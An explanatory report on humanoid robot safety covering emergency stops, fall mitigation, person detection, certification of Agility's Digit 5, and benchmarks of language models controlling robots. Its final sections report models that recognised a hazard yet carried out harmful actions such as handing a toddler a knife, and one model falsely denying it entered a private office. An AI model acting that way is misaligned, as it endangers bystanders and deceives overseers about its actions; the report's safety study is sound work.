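| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Certified devices; value not yet calculated |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ (two contactors) | No figure for the robot's computer and balancing policy |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | No figure |

The value for the contactors corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 690 million hours. The humanoid cell has no contactors, because cutting the power would make the robot fall. The stop command travels over a wireless link with a certified safety protocol to a program on the robot's computer, which commands the walking policy to halt and stand. The computer has no safety rating, and the policy is Unitree's own. Nobody has established how often either of them fails dangerously, so the failure rate of the whole chain can't be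 calculated, which affects certification.

The researchers deliberately put the receiving program on the robot. The program handles the command in a standard industrial programming language, so the unrated part starts at a clearly defined point. This makes the gap easier to study but doesn't close it.

Ding and colleagues also added up the delays in stopping the robot. The light curtain takes 11 milliseconds, the input module 4 to 10, the safety controller 15 to 40, the radio link 30 to 39 and the program on the robot 5 to 20. The robot then takes another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. They put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, roughly 90% of it the robot's own stopping time. A robot that kept walking at 1 m/s for that long would cover more than a third of the cell's length. The total delay also determines how far the light curtain has to be from the robot.

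The worst-case figure seems slightly too low, because it matches the sum only if the radio link works normally. The safety protocol allows up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, which brings the total to nearly 1.3 seconds.

In the main experiment, the researchers interrupted communication while the robot was moving. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired link and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials, the robot came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. But with so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

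Several important tests are still missing. Ding and colleagues planned 20 to 30 trials each for situations such as a person breaking the light curtain while the robot walks or picks up the cube, but they left the reliability results for later. They haven't published a stopping distance for each walking speed or a rate of unnecessary stops. They argue that a stop on one foot is the worst case, but give no separate results for it. They also didn't test a fault in the balancing policy itself, such as a failed sensor during the stop. They describe the work as a feasibility study and don't claim that the whole system meets any performance level.

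The stop doesn't fit the standard categories well either. A category 0 stop would drop the robot. The researchers tentatively compare their stop to category 1, but a category 1 stop ends with the power off, and this robot needs power for as long as it stands. Category 2, which leaves the power on, seems the closer match. Anyone who walks up to the standing robot depends on its balancing policy, and a software crash or an empty battery could still make the robot fall.

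### Checking in advance whether a stop would work

Since some moments are worse than others for a stop, a robot could check continuously whether a stop would still succeed. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to do this on a G1. Three of the Siemens researchers worked on this study too. The network estimates

$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr\big(\text{the robot reaches the stopping pose in time, with no failure on the way} \mid x\big)$$

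where $x$ is the robot's state at the moment the stop begins. A failure is a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its limit. The stopping pose is an upright stance with both feet on the ground and the arms in a fixed position, and a separate trained policy brings the robot there.

To get training data, the researchers recorded the robot taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it to another area and releasing it. They put a simulated robot into many of the recorded states, triggered a stop from each and noted whether the stop succeeded. Most states were easy, so after each round of training they found the kinds of state the network still got wrong and sampled more of those. With 7,339 examples, the network recognised 87.9% of the states from which a simulated stop would fail. Ordinary sampling needed 12,564 examples to reach 89.2%.

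The monitor can trigger a stop before the robot reaches a state where it can no longer stop safely. It can also hold back a stop that would make the robot fall. Holding back a stop is harder to justify, because a person may have pressed the stop button to free a trapped hand.

A more cautious monitor raises more false alarms. At the most cautious setting tested in simulation, it flagged 99.4% of the unsafe states but also 38% of the safe ones. A middle setting correctly classified about 94% of both safe and unsafe states. On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states but only 70.0% of the safe ones, so it would often have interrupted the robot's work.

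Even the results for the real G1 depend on simulation, because simulated stops determined which of the real robot's states counted as unsafe. An augmented-reality headset displayed virtual surroundings, so the robot could "collide" with a conveyor without hitting anything. This is a sensible way to avoid breaking robots, but it doesn't show how often a real stop would have failed.

The study also covers balance less than its subject suggests, because in most of the unsafe stops the legs stayed still and the upper body hit something. The risk was highest while the robot picked up or put down the object, and the monitor rated steady walking as safe. With higher simulated floor friction, which makes a robot more likely to trip over its own feet in a sudden stop, the monitor detected 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%.

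Recognising more than 99% of unsafe states is not enough to satisfy SIL 2, a grade on another scale for the reliability of safety functions, although Sun and colleagues argue that it is. The figure counts a network's mistakes on one simulated task and leaves out failures of the sensors, the computer and the stopping policy. The later paper by Ding and colleagues more carefully describes the monitor's output as a probability, not a certifiable guarantee.

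### Falling with less force

If a fall is unavoidable, the robot can still reduce the impact. Meng and colleagues trained two networks for the G1, using about 82,000 simulated runs with pushes, slips, trips, delays and sensor errors. One network checks 50 times a second whether the robot is stable or falling. When it detects a fall, the other takes control and moves the joints to soften the landing.

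The warning comes an average of 0.41 seconds before impact. The robot can use it, but it hardly helps a bystander, who would cover only about 0.66 m in that time when walking away at 1.6 m/s.

False alarms are serious because they make a robot that was walking normally throw itself to the floor. The detector misclassifies 0.06% of stable states. At 50 checks a second, that would mean one false alarm every 33 seconds if the errors were spread evenly and a single one triggered a fall. The real rate is probably much lower, since errors tend to come in clusters and the simulated runs contained many disturbances. The detector gave no false alarms when the researchers pushed the real robot, but the rate per hour of ordinary work is still unknown.

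In simulation, the trained fall reduced the average peak force to about 1,300 N, 68% less than with the walking policy and 59% less than in damping mode. On the real robot, the researchers measured impulse (force added up over time), which was 22% lower than in damping mode, at 286 instead of 367 N·s. The results are compatible, because spreading an impact over a longer time lowers its peak, but the real test doesn't confirm the reduction in peak force. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it can't be relied on in a fall down stairs.

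All of this is designed to protect the robot. The reward formula penalises contact with the head and hands a thousand times as heavily as contact with the shins, and has no term for a person nearby. The robot learned to brace itself with its arms, which could hit someone standing next to it. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also aims to protect the robot, on the grounds that damage to any single part means repairs and financial loss.

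In *Robot Crash Course* (2025), Strauch, Müller and colleagues trained a policy that falls softly and ends in a pose chosen by the user, and tested it on a real two-legged robot. A similar policy could perhaps also protect people by learning to fall away from them, if the robot had reliable information about where they were. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) presents a single policy that softens the fall and gets the robot back on its feet. A robot that stands up by itself is convenient in a laboratory, but it might hit someone who has come to help.

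Soft covers can reduce the force of an impact without any software. Wang and colleagues used a material that stays flexible in normal movement and stiffens on impact. In a drop test with a 5 kg weight, a 6 mm layer reduced the peak force by 70%. Wearing the covers, their humanoid survived more than thirty falls in a row. The covers reduced the peak pressure on the floor under its torso from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals, and the peak pressure when its arm struck a sandbag from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. They also trained the robot to land on its knees first, where the padding was thicker. The covers would make a fall onto a person less harmful, but a 42 kg robot would still land on the person, and none of the tests measured the effect of that.

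### Sitting down before the power goes off

It is safer to lower the robot before cutting the power. A robot sitting with its weight on the floor does not need to balance, so switching it off is nearly as safe as switching off an industrial arm, although raised arms or a load might still drop. If the 70 kg robot's centre of mass is at 0.4 m, it has about 275 J left to release, less than half as much as when it stands.

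Agility Robotics, the US maker of the humanoid Digit, arrived at this approach after a safety device caused falls. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot to reduce risk, but Digit fell whenever communication failed. The twelve Siemens trials tested the same kind of failure, and the robot stayed on its feet.

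Agility then added an onboard safety controller, which can step in if the main software makes an error, and a category 1 stop that also works when communication fails. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at performance level d. Neither article gives a failure rate for the robot's balancing during the stop, and Ding and colleagues couldn't rate this balancing either. Agility didn't consider these measures sufficient and kept its robots behind barriers.

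Agility's next model, Digit 5, which came out in September 2026, is meant to work near people without barriers. Depending on the situation, it avoids a person, stops or sits down. In a promotional video, it drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that humanoids with legs are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. For work on flat floors, a heavy wheeled base may be the simplest remedy, because it stays upright without power.

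Sitting down requires the balance controller to work until the robot reaches the floor, so this method can't help if that controller has failed. It also takes time. Even in free fall, a robot would need 0.3 seconds to lower its centre of mass by 0.45 m, and a controlled movement takes longer. The robot therefore has to detect a person early enough to be on the floor before they come within reach.

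## Detecting people and keeping a safe distance

A robot behind a barrier can stop late or fall over without hurting anyone, and it doesn't need to detect people. For this reason, Agility Robotics has put every Digit robot it has deployed behind physical barriers. The robots that injured spectators at shows often had no barrier around them.

Barriers take up a lot of space. In a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argues that nobody can fit 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a "10-by-20" plexiglass enclosure. If Diez meant feet, that is about 19 m² per robot, or 2,800 m² for all 150.

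Agility's alternative is "cooperative safety", in which the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance. Melonee Wise, then the company's product chief, told Tech Briefs that this differs from "collaborative" safety, where a person and a robot can touch the same piece at the same time. A collaborative robot has to stay within the contact limits for force and pressure, while a cooperative one has to stop moving before anyone reaches it. Wise said no humanoid could yet do this safely.

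In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says that when someone comes down an aisle, the robot must recognise a human and not a stone pillar, then power off parts of itself. A two-legged robot can power off its arms, but not its legs unless it is already sitting.

### How far away a person has to be

The standard ISO 13855 gives a formula for the distance between a protective device, such as a light curtain, and the hazard behind it. Ding and colleagues apply it to their Siemens work cell:

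$$S = K \cdot T + C$$

$K$ is the standard's assumed approach speed, 1.6 m/s for a person walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. $T$ is the time from detection until the robot stops moving. $C$ is an extra distance, added because a hand can reach some way through the curtain before it interrupts a beam. In millimetres, it is $8(d-14)$, where $d$ is the thickness of the thinnest object the curtain reliably detects. If $d$ is 30 mm, $C$ is 128 mm.

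With the worst-case response of 1.1 seconds, which is the sum of the delays in the Siemens cell, the distance is

$$S = 1.6 \times 1.1 + 0.128 \approx 1.9\ \text{m}$$

If the robot also walks towards the person at 0.5 m/s, they approach each other at 2.1 m/s and the distance needed rises to 2.4 m. This is a slight overestimate, because the robot slows down as it stops. If it brakes evenly over the last second, about 2.2 m is enough.

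The cell measures 3 by 1.5 m. If the curtain runs along a long side, no point in the cell is 1.9 m from it, so the curtain must stand well outside the cell. If it runs along a short side, the robot can use only the far 1.1 m of the cell, or 0.6 m if it may walk towards the curtain. Ding and colleagues restrict where the robot may go and how fast it may move. They treat the distance as a worst-case estimate for placing the curtain, not as a certified value.

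The robot's own stopping time of up to one second accounts for 1.6 m of the 1.9 m. If the robot always stopped in 0.3 seconds, the shortest time in the Siemens measurements, 0.8 m would be enough. But the robot takes longer to stop when one foot is in the air than when both are on the ground, so the calculation has to use the longest stopping time. Nobody has certified an upper limit for that time. In the trials with interrupted communication, the robot took up to 1.3 seconds to come to a standstill, which would require a distance of 2.2 m.

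The formula also assumes that people walk. A child running at 3 m/s would cover 3.3 m in 1.1 seconds and could reach the robot while it is still moving.

### Slowing down as a person comes closer

A light curtain triggers the same stop however far away the robot is. Speed and separation monitoring instead measures the distance to the person continuously and lowers the robot's speed as the gap shrinks. Rearranging the formula gives the highest speed $v_r$ at which the robot may approach someone at distance $d$:

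$$v_r \le \frac{d - C}{T} - K$$

The table uses the same $K$ and $C$ as before. With a camera or laser scanner, $C$ would have to cover errors in the measured distance and could well be larger.

| Distance to the person | Highest speed if the response takes 0.4 s | Highest speed if it takes 1.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 5.6 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 2 m | 3.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.8 m/s | must stand still |
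| 1 m | 0.6 m/s | must stand still |

The slower robot must have stopped by the time a person is 1.9 m away, so in a 3 m wide aisle it would have to stop for nearly everyone who passed. A circle with a radius of 2.4 m covers about 18 m², nearly as much floor as Diez's plexiglass enclosure. The circle is still more practical than a wall because it moves with the robot and people may enter it, although the robot then has to stop.

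With a fixed arm, engineers know where the base is and can measure the stopping time for different speeds and loads. The part of a humanoid nearest a person may be a hand, an elbow or a raised knee, and it changes with every step. An H1's hand can in theory reach 4.5 m/s within a twentieth of a second, much faster than the robot walks, so walking speed is a poor guide to how soon the robot could hit someone. A simple precaution is to measure from the torso and add the full length of the arm. A 0.6 m arm would increase the 1.9 m distance to 2.5 m.

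The formula ensures that the robot has stopped by the time the person arrives, but a standing humanoid can still fall on someone next to it. To prevent this, the robot would have to be sitting by then. If detecting the person and sitting down took two seconds in total, the process would have to start when the person was 3.3 m away.

Ding and colleagues left speed and separation monitoring for later work. They note that earlier research on it covers how to trigger a stop but not how a legged robot can stop safely. Their G1 also has a laser scanner that stops it in front of obstacles, but they exclude this function from the safety case because nobody has established how reliable it is or whether it is independent of the rest of the robot.

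### What a neural network can miss

A light curtain reacts to anything thick enough to interrupt a beam, including a child's arm, so it doesn't have to recognise people. A humanoid that stopped for every object could not pick up a box or walk up to a shelf, so it needs software that distinguishes people from other objects.

That software is usually a neural network trained on labelled images. It marks the areas of each camera image that may contain a person and gives each area a score. The robot treats any area that scores above a chosen threshold as a person. Raising the threshold reduces unnecessary stops for objects such as coat stands but makes the robot more likely to miss someone.

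Training images mostly show people standing or walking, unless developers collect others. The detector may therefore give a low score to a worker who kneels behind a pallet or lies on the floor after a fall, and a person on the floor is especially at risk from a walking robot. Missing someone in a single image matters little, because the next one follows within a fraction of a second, but misses aren't random. If the network misses someone because of an unusual posture or a large box in their arms, it will probably miss them in every image until they move. A detector that misses 5% of images can therefore miss ten in a row, which would almost never happen if the misses were random.

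Children are smaller, so they occupy less of the image. A system with a single camera might also misjudge how far away they are. If it calculates distance from apparent height using an adult height of 1.75 m, it places a 1.1 m tall child who is 2 m away at about 3.2 m. According to the table, the slower robot could then walk towards the child at 1 m/s when it should have slowed almost to a stop. Laser scanners and stereo cameras avoid this error because they measure distance directly.

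No sensor on the robot can detect someone behind a solid shelf. If a person steps out 1.5 m in front of a robot that needs 1.1 seconds to stop, the robot can't stop in time even if it detects them immediately. It therefore has to slow down before every blind corner or receive information from cameras elsewhere in the building.

Even a detector that rarely fails can miss many people when it is used across a large fleet. Suppose people approach each robot 20 times an hour, and the detector misses one approach in 10,000. A fleet of 100 robots working 20 hours a day would miss four people a day on average. Most of them would probably come to no harm, since the robot might be standing still or the person might step aside. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than one in 10,000, developers would need about 30,000 test approaches without a miss. The tests would also have to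 include enough people who are kneeling, half-hidden or oddly dressed.

It is unclear how close current detectors come to such a rate. *Built for the Real World*, which sets out Agility's approach, gives two principles for using AI in safety functions. The first is measurable performance, and the second is monitoring robots in use so that the company notices when a model underperforms or meets new conditions. Both are sensible, but the article gives no miss rate for Digit.

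### Making a detector dependable enough

A second detector helps if it fails in different situations from the first. If each misses one person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person only once in a million. In practice, some causes make both detectors miss. For duplicate hardware, Ding and colleagues use a cautious estimate that 10% of failures have a common cause. If the same share applied to the two detectors, both would miss the same person about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if the misses were independent. Two networks trained on the same images probably share more than a tenth of their misses.

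Sensors of different kinds share fewer weaknesses than sensors of the same kind. Poor light can disable two cameras at once but doesn't affect a laser scanner, which supplies its own light. A scanner can't easily distinguish a person from a pillar, but it can detect that something is there. The robot could then assume that any object it can't identify is a person. This would cause some unnecessary stops, which are much safer than failing to detect a person, as long as the robot can stop without falling.

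The computer that runs the detector can also fail. A separate safety controller can check that new results keep arriving and stop the robot if they don't. But it won't stop the robot if the network misses a person and still sends its result on time and in the right format, and reliable hardware doesn't prevent that mistake.

### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

On 22 June 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a package of computer hardware, software and inspection services for robot safety. Agility was the first company to adopt parts of it, for Digit's person detection.

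The hardware, IGX Thor, runs large neural networks on its main processors. NVIDIA says the same module has a "safety island" with its own power supply, clock and connections, so a crash in the main processors shouldn't disable it. Developers can also run a calculation on two different kinds of processor and compare the results. This can catch a faulty circuit, but if both processors run the same network and it fails to detect a kneeling worker, the comparison won't reveal the error.

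The Outside-In Safety Blueprint, another part of Halos, uses cameras mounted around the building. A network tracks people and vehicles in the images and reports events, such as someone entering a marked area. Another program combines the reports from several cameras. A simple decision program on the safety island then sends the robot a command to stop or change speed.

A monitor checks the images from the outside cameras for blockages, lost connections and conditions unlike those the network was trained on, such as dimmed lights. If it finds a problem, the system stops relying on those cameras and the robot falls back on its onboard safety functions. This is a good precaution against steam or darkness, but it is less clear whether the monitor would notice if the network failed to recognise someone in a sharp, well-lit image.

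NVIDIA's main example is a forklift that loads trailers. Its onboard sensors misclassify cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so the forklift moves very slowly or stops. When the building's cameras show no workers in the loading area, the system switches off the forklift's onboard safety functions. It switches them back on when someone enters.

The arrangement speeds up loading, but it makes missing a person more dangerous, because that person also loses the protection of the onboard sensors. The program that combines reports passes on only those with high confidence and discards late ones. This reduces false alarms, but even a doubtful sighting of a worker should keep the onboard protection on. Developers can change these rules, so the safety of an installation depends partly on how they set them. For a humanoid, it would be safer to use outside cameras only to add stops, never to remove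 protection.

### Digit 5 and its approvals

Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026). The robot detects people with cameras and similar sensors connected to an IGX Thor computer. Tangermann quotes Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, as saying that whether the robot avoids the person, stops or sits down depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". Digit 5 also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves.

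Agility's video shows Digit 5 dropping to its knees when a person appears, at least once and in a scene the company chose. It doesn't show how often the robot would miss someone or at what distance it reacts. Lowering itself matters more for this model than for lighter ones. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) lists Digit 5 at 129 kg and about 1.81 m tall, so a fall could seriously injure someone standing nearly two metres away.

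MoveTheNeedle.news reports that an independent safety controller on the robot can intervene without a cloud connection. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics that adds a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately, and external systems that extend detection beyond Digit's own sensors. These systems could help at blind corners. The pendant is useful when someone notices a problem, but it would seldom help in the second or so before a collision.

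Agility's existing approvals concern earlier Digits. The company described a safety controller whose functions meet performance level d in its announcement on Business Wire. An earlier Digit also passed an evaluation at an e-commerce customer's warehouse, carried out by a test laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace regulator. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* presents this as proof that Digit is ready for real-world use, but also says that such evaluations apply only to the site evaluated. Since all deployed Digits worked behind barriers, passing the evaluation is no evidence that a Digit can detect people reliably.

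Agility plans to have NVIDIA's inspection laboratory check Digit 5 first. The laboratory checks whether a customer has correctly built Halos into its product and issues an inspection certificate. The customer takes this to an outside body, such as the German testing organisations TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD, for final certification. A US accreditation board has approved the laboratory, but NVIDIA is inspecting products that contain its own components, so the outside body's decision matters more.

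NVIDIA's wording can make the certification process sound more advanced than it is. In a technical article, NVIDIA calls the Halos Core software "certified to automotive safety standards", but in its press release it mentions only an inspection by TÜV SÜD under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles. NVIDIA also calls the safety island "SIL 3 capable", which means that it is suitable for use in a system with that high reliability grade. A robot doesn't get the grade just by containing it.

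| Item | Latest reported status | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Digit's safety controller | Company states performance level d | Certain safety functions | Business Wire |
| Earlier Digit in a warehouse | Passed a field evaluation | One customer's site | Agility Robotics |
| Thor chip and Halos Core | Inspected by TÜV SÜD | Road-vehicle standard | NVIDIA |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and sensor connection | Inspection by TÜV Rheinland under way in June 2026 | Readiness for certification | NVIDIA |
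| Trailer loading with outside cameras | Safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland | Forklift example | NVIDIA |
| Digit 5 near people without barriers | Announced, still in development in November 2026 | Planned industrial use | MoveTheNeedle.news |

In the McKinsey interview, Agility's chief executive prematurely said of cooperative safety, "we have solved it." MoveTheNeedle.news still described it as a development objective on 11 November 2026. Agility is due to deliver Digit 5 to its first customers in the first half of 2027 and aims to make it generally available at the end of that year. The logistics company GXO will start using the older Digit 4 at two more sites in early 2027 and switch to Digit 5 later.

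Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation with its robots. Those hours provide useful evidence about wear, falls and failed grasps, but much less about how well a Digit detects people, because barriers kept people away from the robots.

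## Dangerous choices by the models that interpret instructions

A robot that detects every person and never loses its balance can still act dangerously, for example by gently handing a toddler a kitchen knife. Semantic safety means avoiding actions that are dangerous because of what they mean in context, even when the robot carries them out without a fault.

These errors start in the top layers of the control system. A model may misinterpret the scene, follow a harmful request, continue a task after detecting a hazard, or act on an object that isn't there.

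### A pan of hot oil near a child

Suppose someone has just finished frying and tells a home robot to move the pan from the stove to the table. The pan holds oil at 180 °C, and a two-year-old is standing at the table. The instruction is ordinary, and the danger is visible only in the camera image.

A reasoning model in the robot's top layer writes the plan, such as gripping the handle, lifting the pan, walking to the table and putting the pan down.

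The reasoning model could mistake the still surface of the oil for the bottom of an empty pan. It could recognise the oil but leave the child out of the plan, because the instruction mentions only a pan, a stove and a table. It could account for the child but choose a spot 30 cm from her, which avoids a collision but leaves the handle within her reach. Or it could plan to use a heatproof mat that isn't there, because such mats often appear next to pans in its training images. If the user adds that the child wants to hold the pan, the request is dangerous and the model should refuse.

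The vision-language-action model then receives a short subtask, such as "put the pan on the table", and outputs a chunk of movements. The child can step towards the pan while the robot is carrying them out. The balance controller treats the oil only as extra weight on one arm. The robot puts the pan down softly, and a few seconds later the child pulls on the handle. The robot's movements are well within the limits for force and pressure, but those limits don't cover heat.

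### Why a refusal in words may not reach the arm

The text-and-image model behind a vision-language-action model may have learned to refuse harmful requests, but its later training on demonstrations covers only movements. Some vision-language-action models use action tokens. The developers divide the range of each movement into small intervals and give each interval a token, much as a language model has a token for each word or part of a word. If the hand can move up to 5 cm either way per step and there are 256 intervals, one token stands for a movement about 0.4 mm wide. Training minimises

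$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, \ell)$$

where $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action, $I_t$ the image and $\ell$ the instruction. The loss falls as the network assigns more probability to what the demonstrator did.

Other models start from random numbers and turn them into a chunk of movements $A$ in several small steps:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, I_t, \ell)$$

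Here $v_\theta$ is the network's output and $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. Whatever the image shows, the procedure ends in some movement.

Neither method has an output that means "no". The robot could refuse by staying still, but the demonstrations show people completing tasks, so it learns to act. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested five such models whose training data contained no refusals. The original network may still distinguish a safe scene from a dangerous one, but the training doesn't teach the model to use that distinction when it controls the arm. According to *HazardArena* (2026), it is unclear whether such knowledge restrains a model when the requested movement is physically possible.

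This results from the training data, and developers could change it by adding demonstrations in which the robot stops or asks for help. They could also let a general-purpose model control the robot through a list of commands, such as "pick up the object at this point in the image". The list can include "refuse", so that when the model refuses, the arm also stops.

### What language models can do with a robot

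General-purpose models can already complete many robot tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

The result depends heavily on how developers connect the model to the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a trained controller. Delay is another limitation, which *Robot-Use Agents* attributes to the models' reasoning time and slow internet connections. The paper also warns that control by a language model may be less reliable than established robot software.

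Models built for robots are also improving. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the hands and arms of a humanoid that picked and packed parts with a 96% success rate, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the model can control an entire humanoid body, including balance, stepping and squatting. If it misinterprets an instruction, the robot can move its legs wrongly as well as its arms.

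### Models that recognise a risk and act anyway

Early research tested the models in text alone, with no robot carrying out the tasks. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt et al., 2025) reports that several language models accepted harmful tasks for a robot, such as taking away a person's mobility aid or waving a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers. The models tested are now old.

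Newer models do much better in their verbal answers, but the improvement only partly carries over to their actions. Chang and colleagues built LBJ-Bench, a set of 91 simulated household scenes in which a robot arm at a table receives an instruction that would cause harm if carried out. They derived the hazards from safety standards and home-insurance surveys and grouped them into fire, hot objects, collision, electricity, poisoning and property damage. In one scene, the model is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. In another, it is told to put a frying pan on a baby just after the pan has come off a lit burner.

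Twelve general-purpose models controlled the arm through a list of commands that included "refuse". Each model received three rewordings of every instruction, for 273 episodes in total per model. In a separate test, the same models only judged whether carrying out the instruction would be risky, answering yes or no. The table shows the results for seven of the twelve, and for one vision-language-action model before and after further training.

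| Model | Judged the instruction risky when asked | Refused when in control | Failed at the task | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 4.0% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 1.8% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 4.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 23.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 22.0% | 69.6% |
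| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 93.8% | 2.9% |
| π0.5, as released | not tested | 0% | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| π0.5, after further training | not tested | 0% | 65.4% | 34.6% |

Across all twelve models, 37.4% of the episodes ended in harm. Qwen3-VL-235B caused very little harm, but only because it failed at nearly every task. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are more worrying because they could do the tasks and seldom refused, even though they had classified more than nine in ten of the same instructions as risky. Chang and colleagues note that developers are more likely to put faster, cheaper models like these in a robot.

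Harm was most common when only the image showed the danger, as in the oil example. It occurred in 49.7% of those scenes, compared with 25.2% when only the words revealed the danger. Poisoning had the highest rate of harm of any category, at 61.1%. Putting a closed bottle of medicine within a baby's reach is easy and looks harmless, and the models mentioned the hazard in only 7.8% of these episodes.

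Chang and colleagues classified the causes of the harmful episodes using the short comments that the models wrote after their actions. In 48.7% of these episodes, the comment never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In 26.2% it mentioned them but didn't indicate any danger, and in 8.7% it described them incorrectly, for instance by saying that a lit stove was off. In the remaining 16.3% the comment acknowledged a danger, but the model had acted anyway. Claude Fable 5.2 placed medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which guarded against a collision but not against poisoning. This classification is only a rough guide to what went wrong inside the models, because a comment written after an action may leave out something that influenced the action.

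Asking the models to write down their reasoning before acting made no real difference. Harm was 41.0% with the reasoning and 39.5% without it. A reminder that the people and animals in the images are living beings helped more, raising refusals from 27.3% to 36.6% and lowering harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. Models with an adjustable amount of reasoning were tested at the low setting, so a higher setting might give better results.

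The benchmark also has important gaps. The simulator has no heat, so "harm" means that the robot has created a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. Every hazard is visible from the start, and 88% of the refusals came before the arm first moved, so the results don't show what a model would do if a child walked in halfway through the task. The hazardous tasks also can't be completed safely, whereas a robot in a real kitchen could often put the pan on a back burner instead of refusing.

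Some models may have taken the scenes for a simulation, which would make their results worse than their behaviour in a real home. Before the researchers added a sentence saying that everything in the images was real, models often called the baby a doll. RoboHarm, a test with real robot arms, reduces this doubt but doesn't remove it. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the group Robocurve gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a robot model called MolmoAct2 control of two-armed robots and assigned them five hazardous tasks. In 300 trials, the models explicitly refused on safety grounds only 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

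*AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) gives a higher figure than the 93% (278 of 300) that those refusals suggest, so the two counts must follow different rules. Some of the tasks are also better evidence than others. Stabbing a baby doll hurts nobody, and a model that recognised the doll may have judged the scene correctly. Putting a screwdriver in a toaster is a more convincing test because the hazard doesn't depend on a stand-in for a person.

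*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

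Bhamidipaty and colleagues mainly blame a poor understanding of the surroundings, whereas Chang and colleagues found misperception to be the rarest cause. The difference may come from the tests, since a robot that moves between rooms has far more to misunderstand than an arm in front of a fixed camera. A humanoid is more like the robot that moves between rooms.

They also found that, in 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. After an accident, investigators should therefore rely on the control log rather than the robot's own account.

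### Telling caution from inability

A low harm rate can mean that a model is careful or that it can't do the task. HazardArena separates the two with pairs of scenes that have the same layout and require the same movements, but only one of which is dangerous. If a model completes the safe scene with probability $c$ and the dangerous one with probability $h$, a simple measure of its restraint is

$$r = 1 - \frac{h}{c}$$

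A model that succeeds in 20% of the safe scenes and 19% of the dangerous ones causes little harm, but its restraint is only 0.05, so the harm rises as the model becomes more capable.

Chang and colleagues observed such a rise after they trained three vision-language-action models on demonstrations without hazards. The models completed more of the safe tasks but also caused more harm. OpenVLA's rate of harm rose from 1.1% to 11.0%. Another version of π0.5, which the developers of an earlier benchmark had trained for safety, caused harm in 20.9% of episodes, about as often as the ordinary release. It was probably not trained on hazards like these, so the result is weak evidence of what better safety training could achieve.

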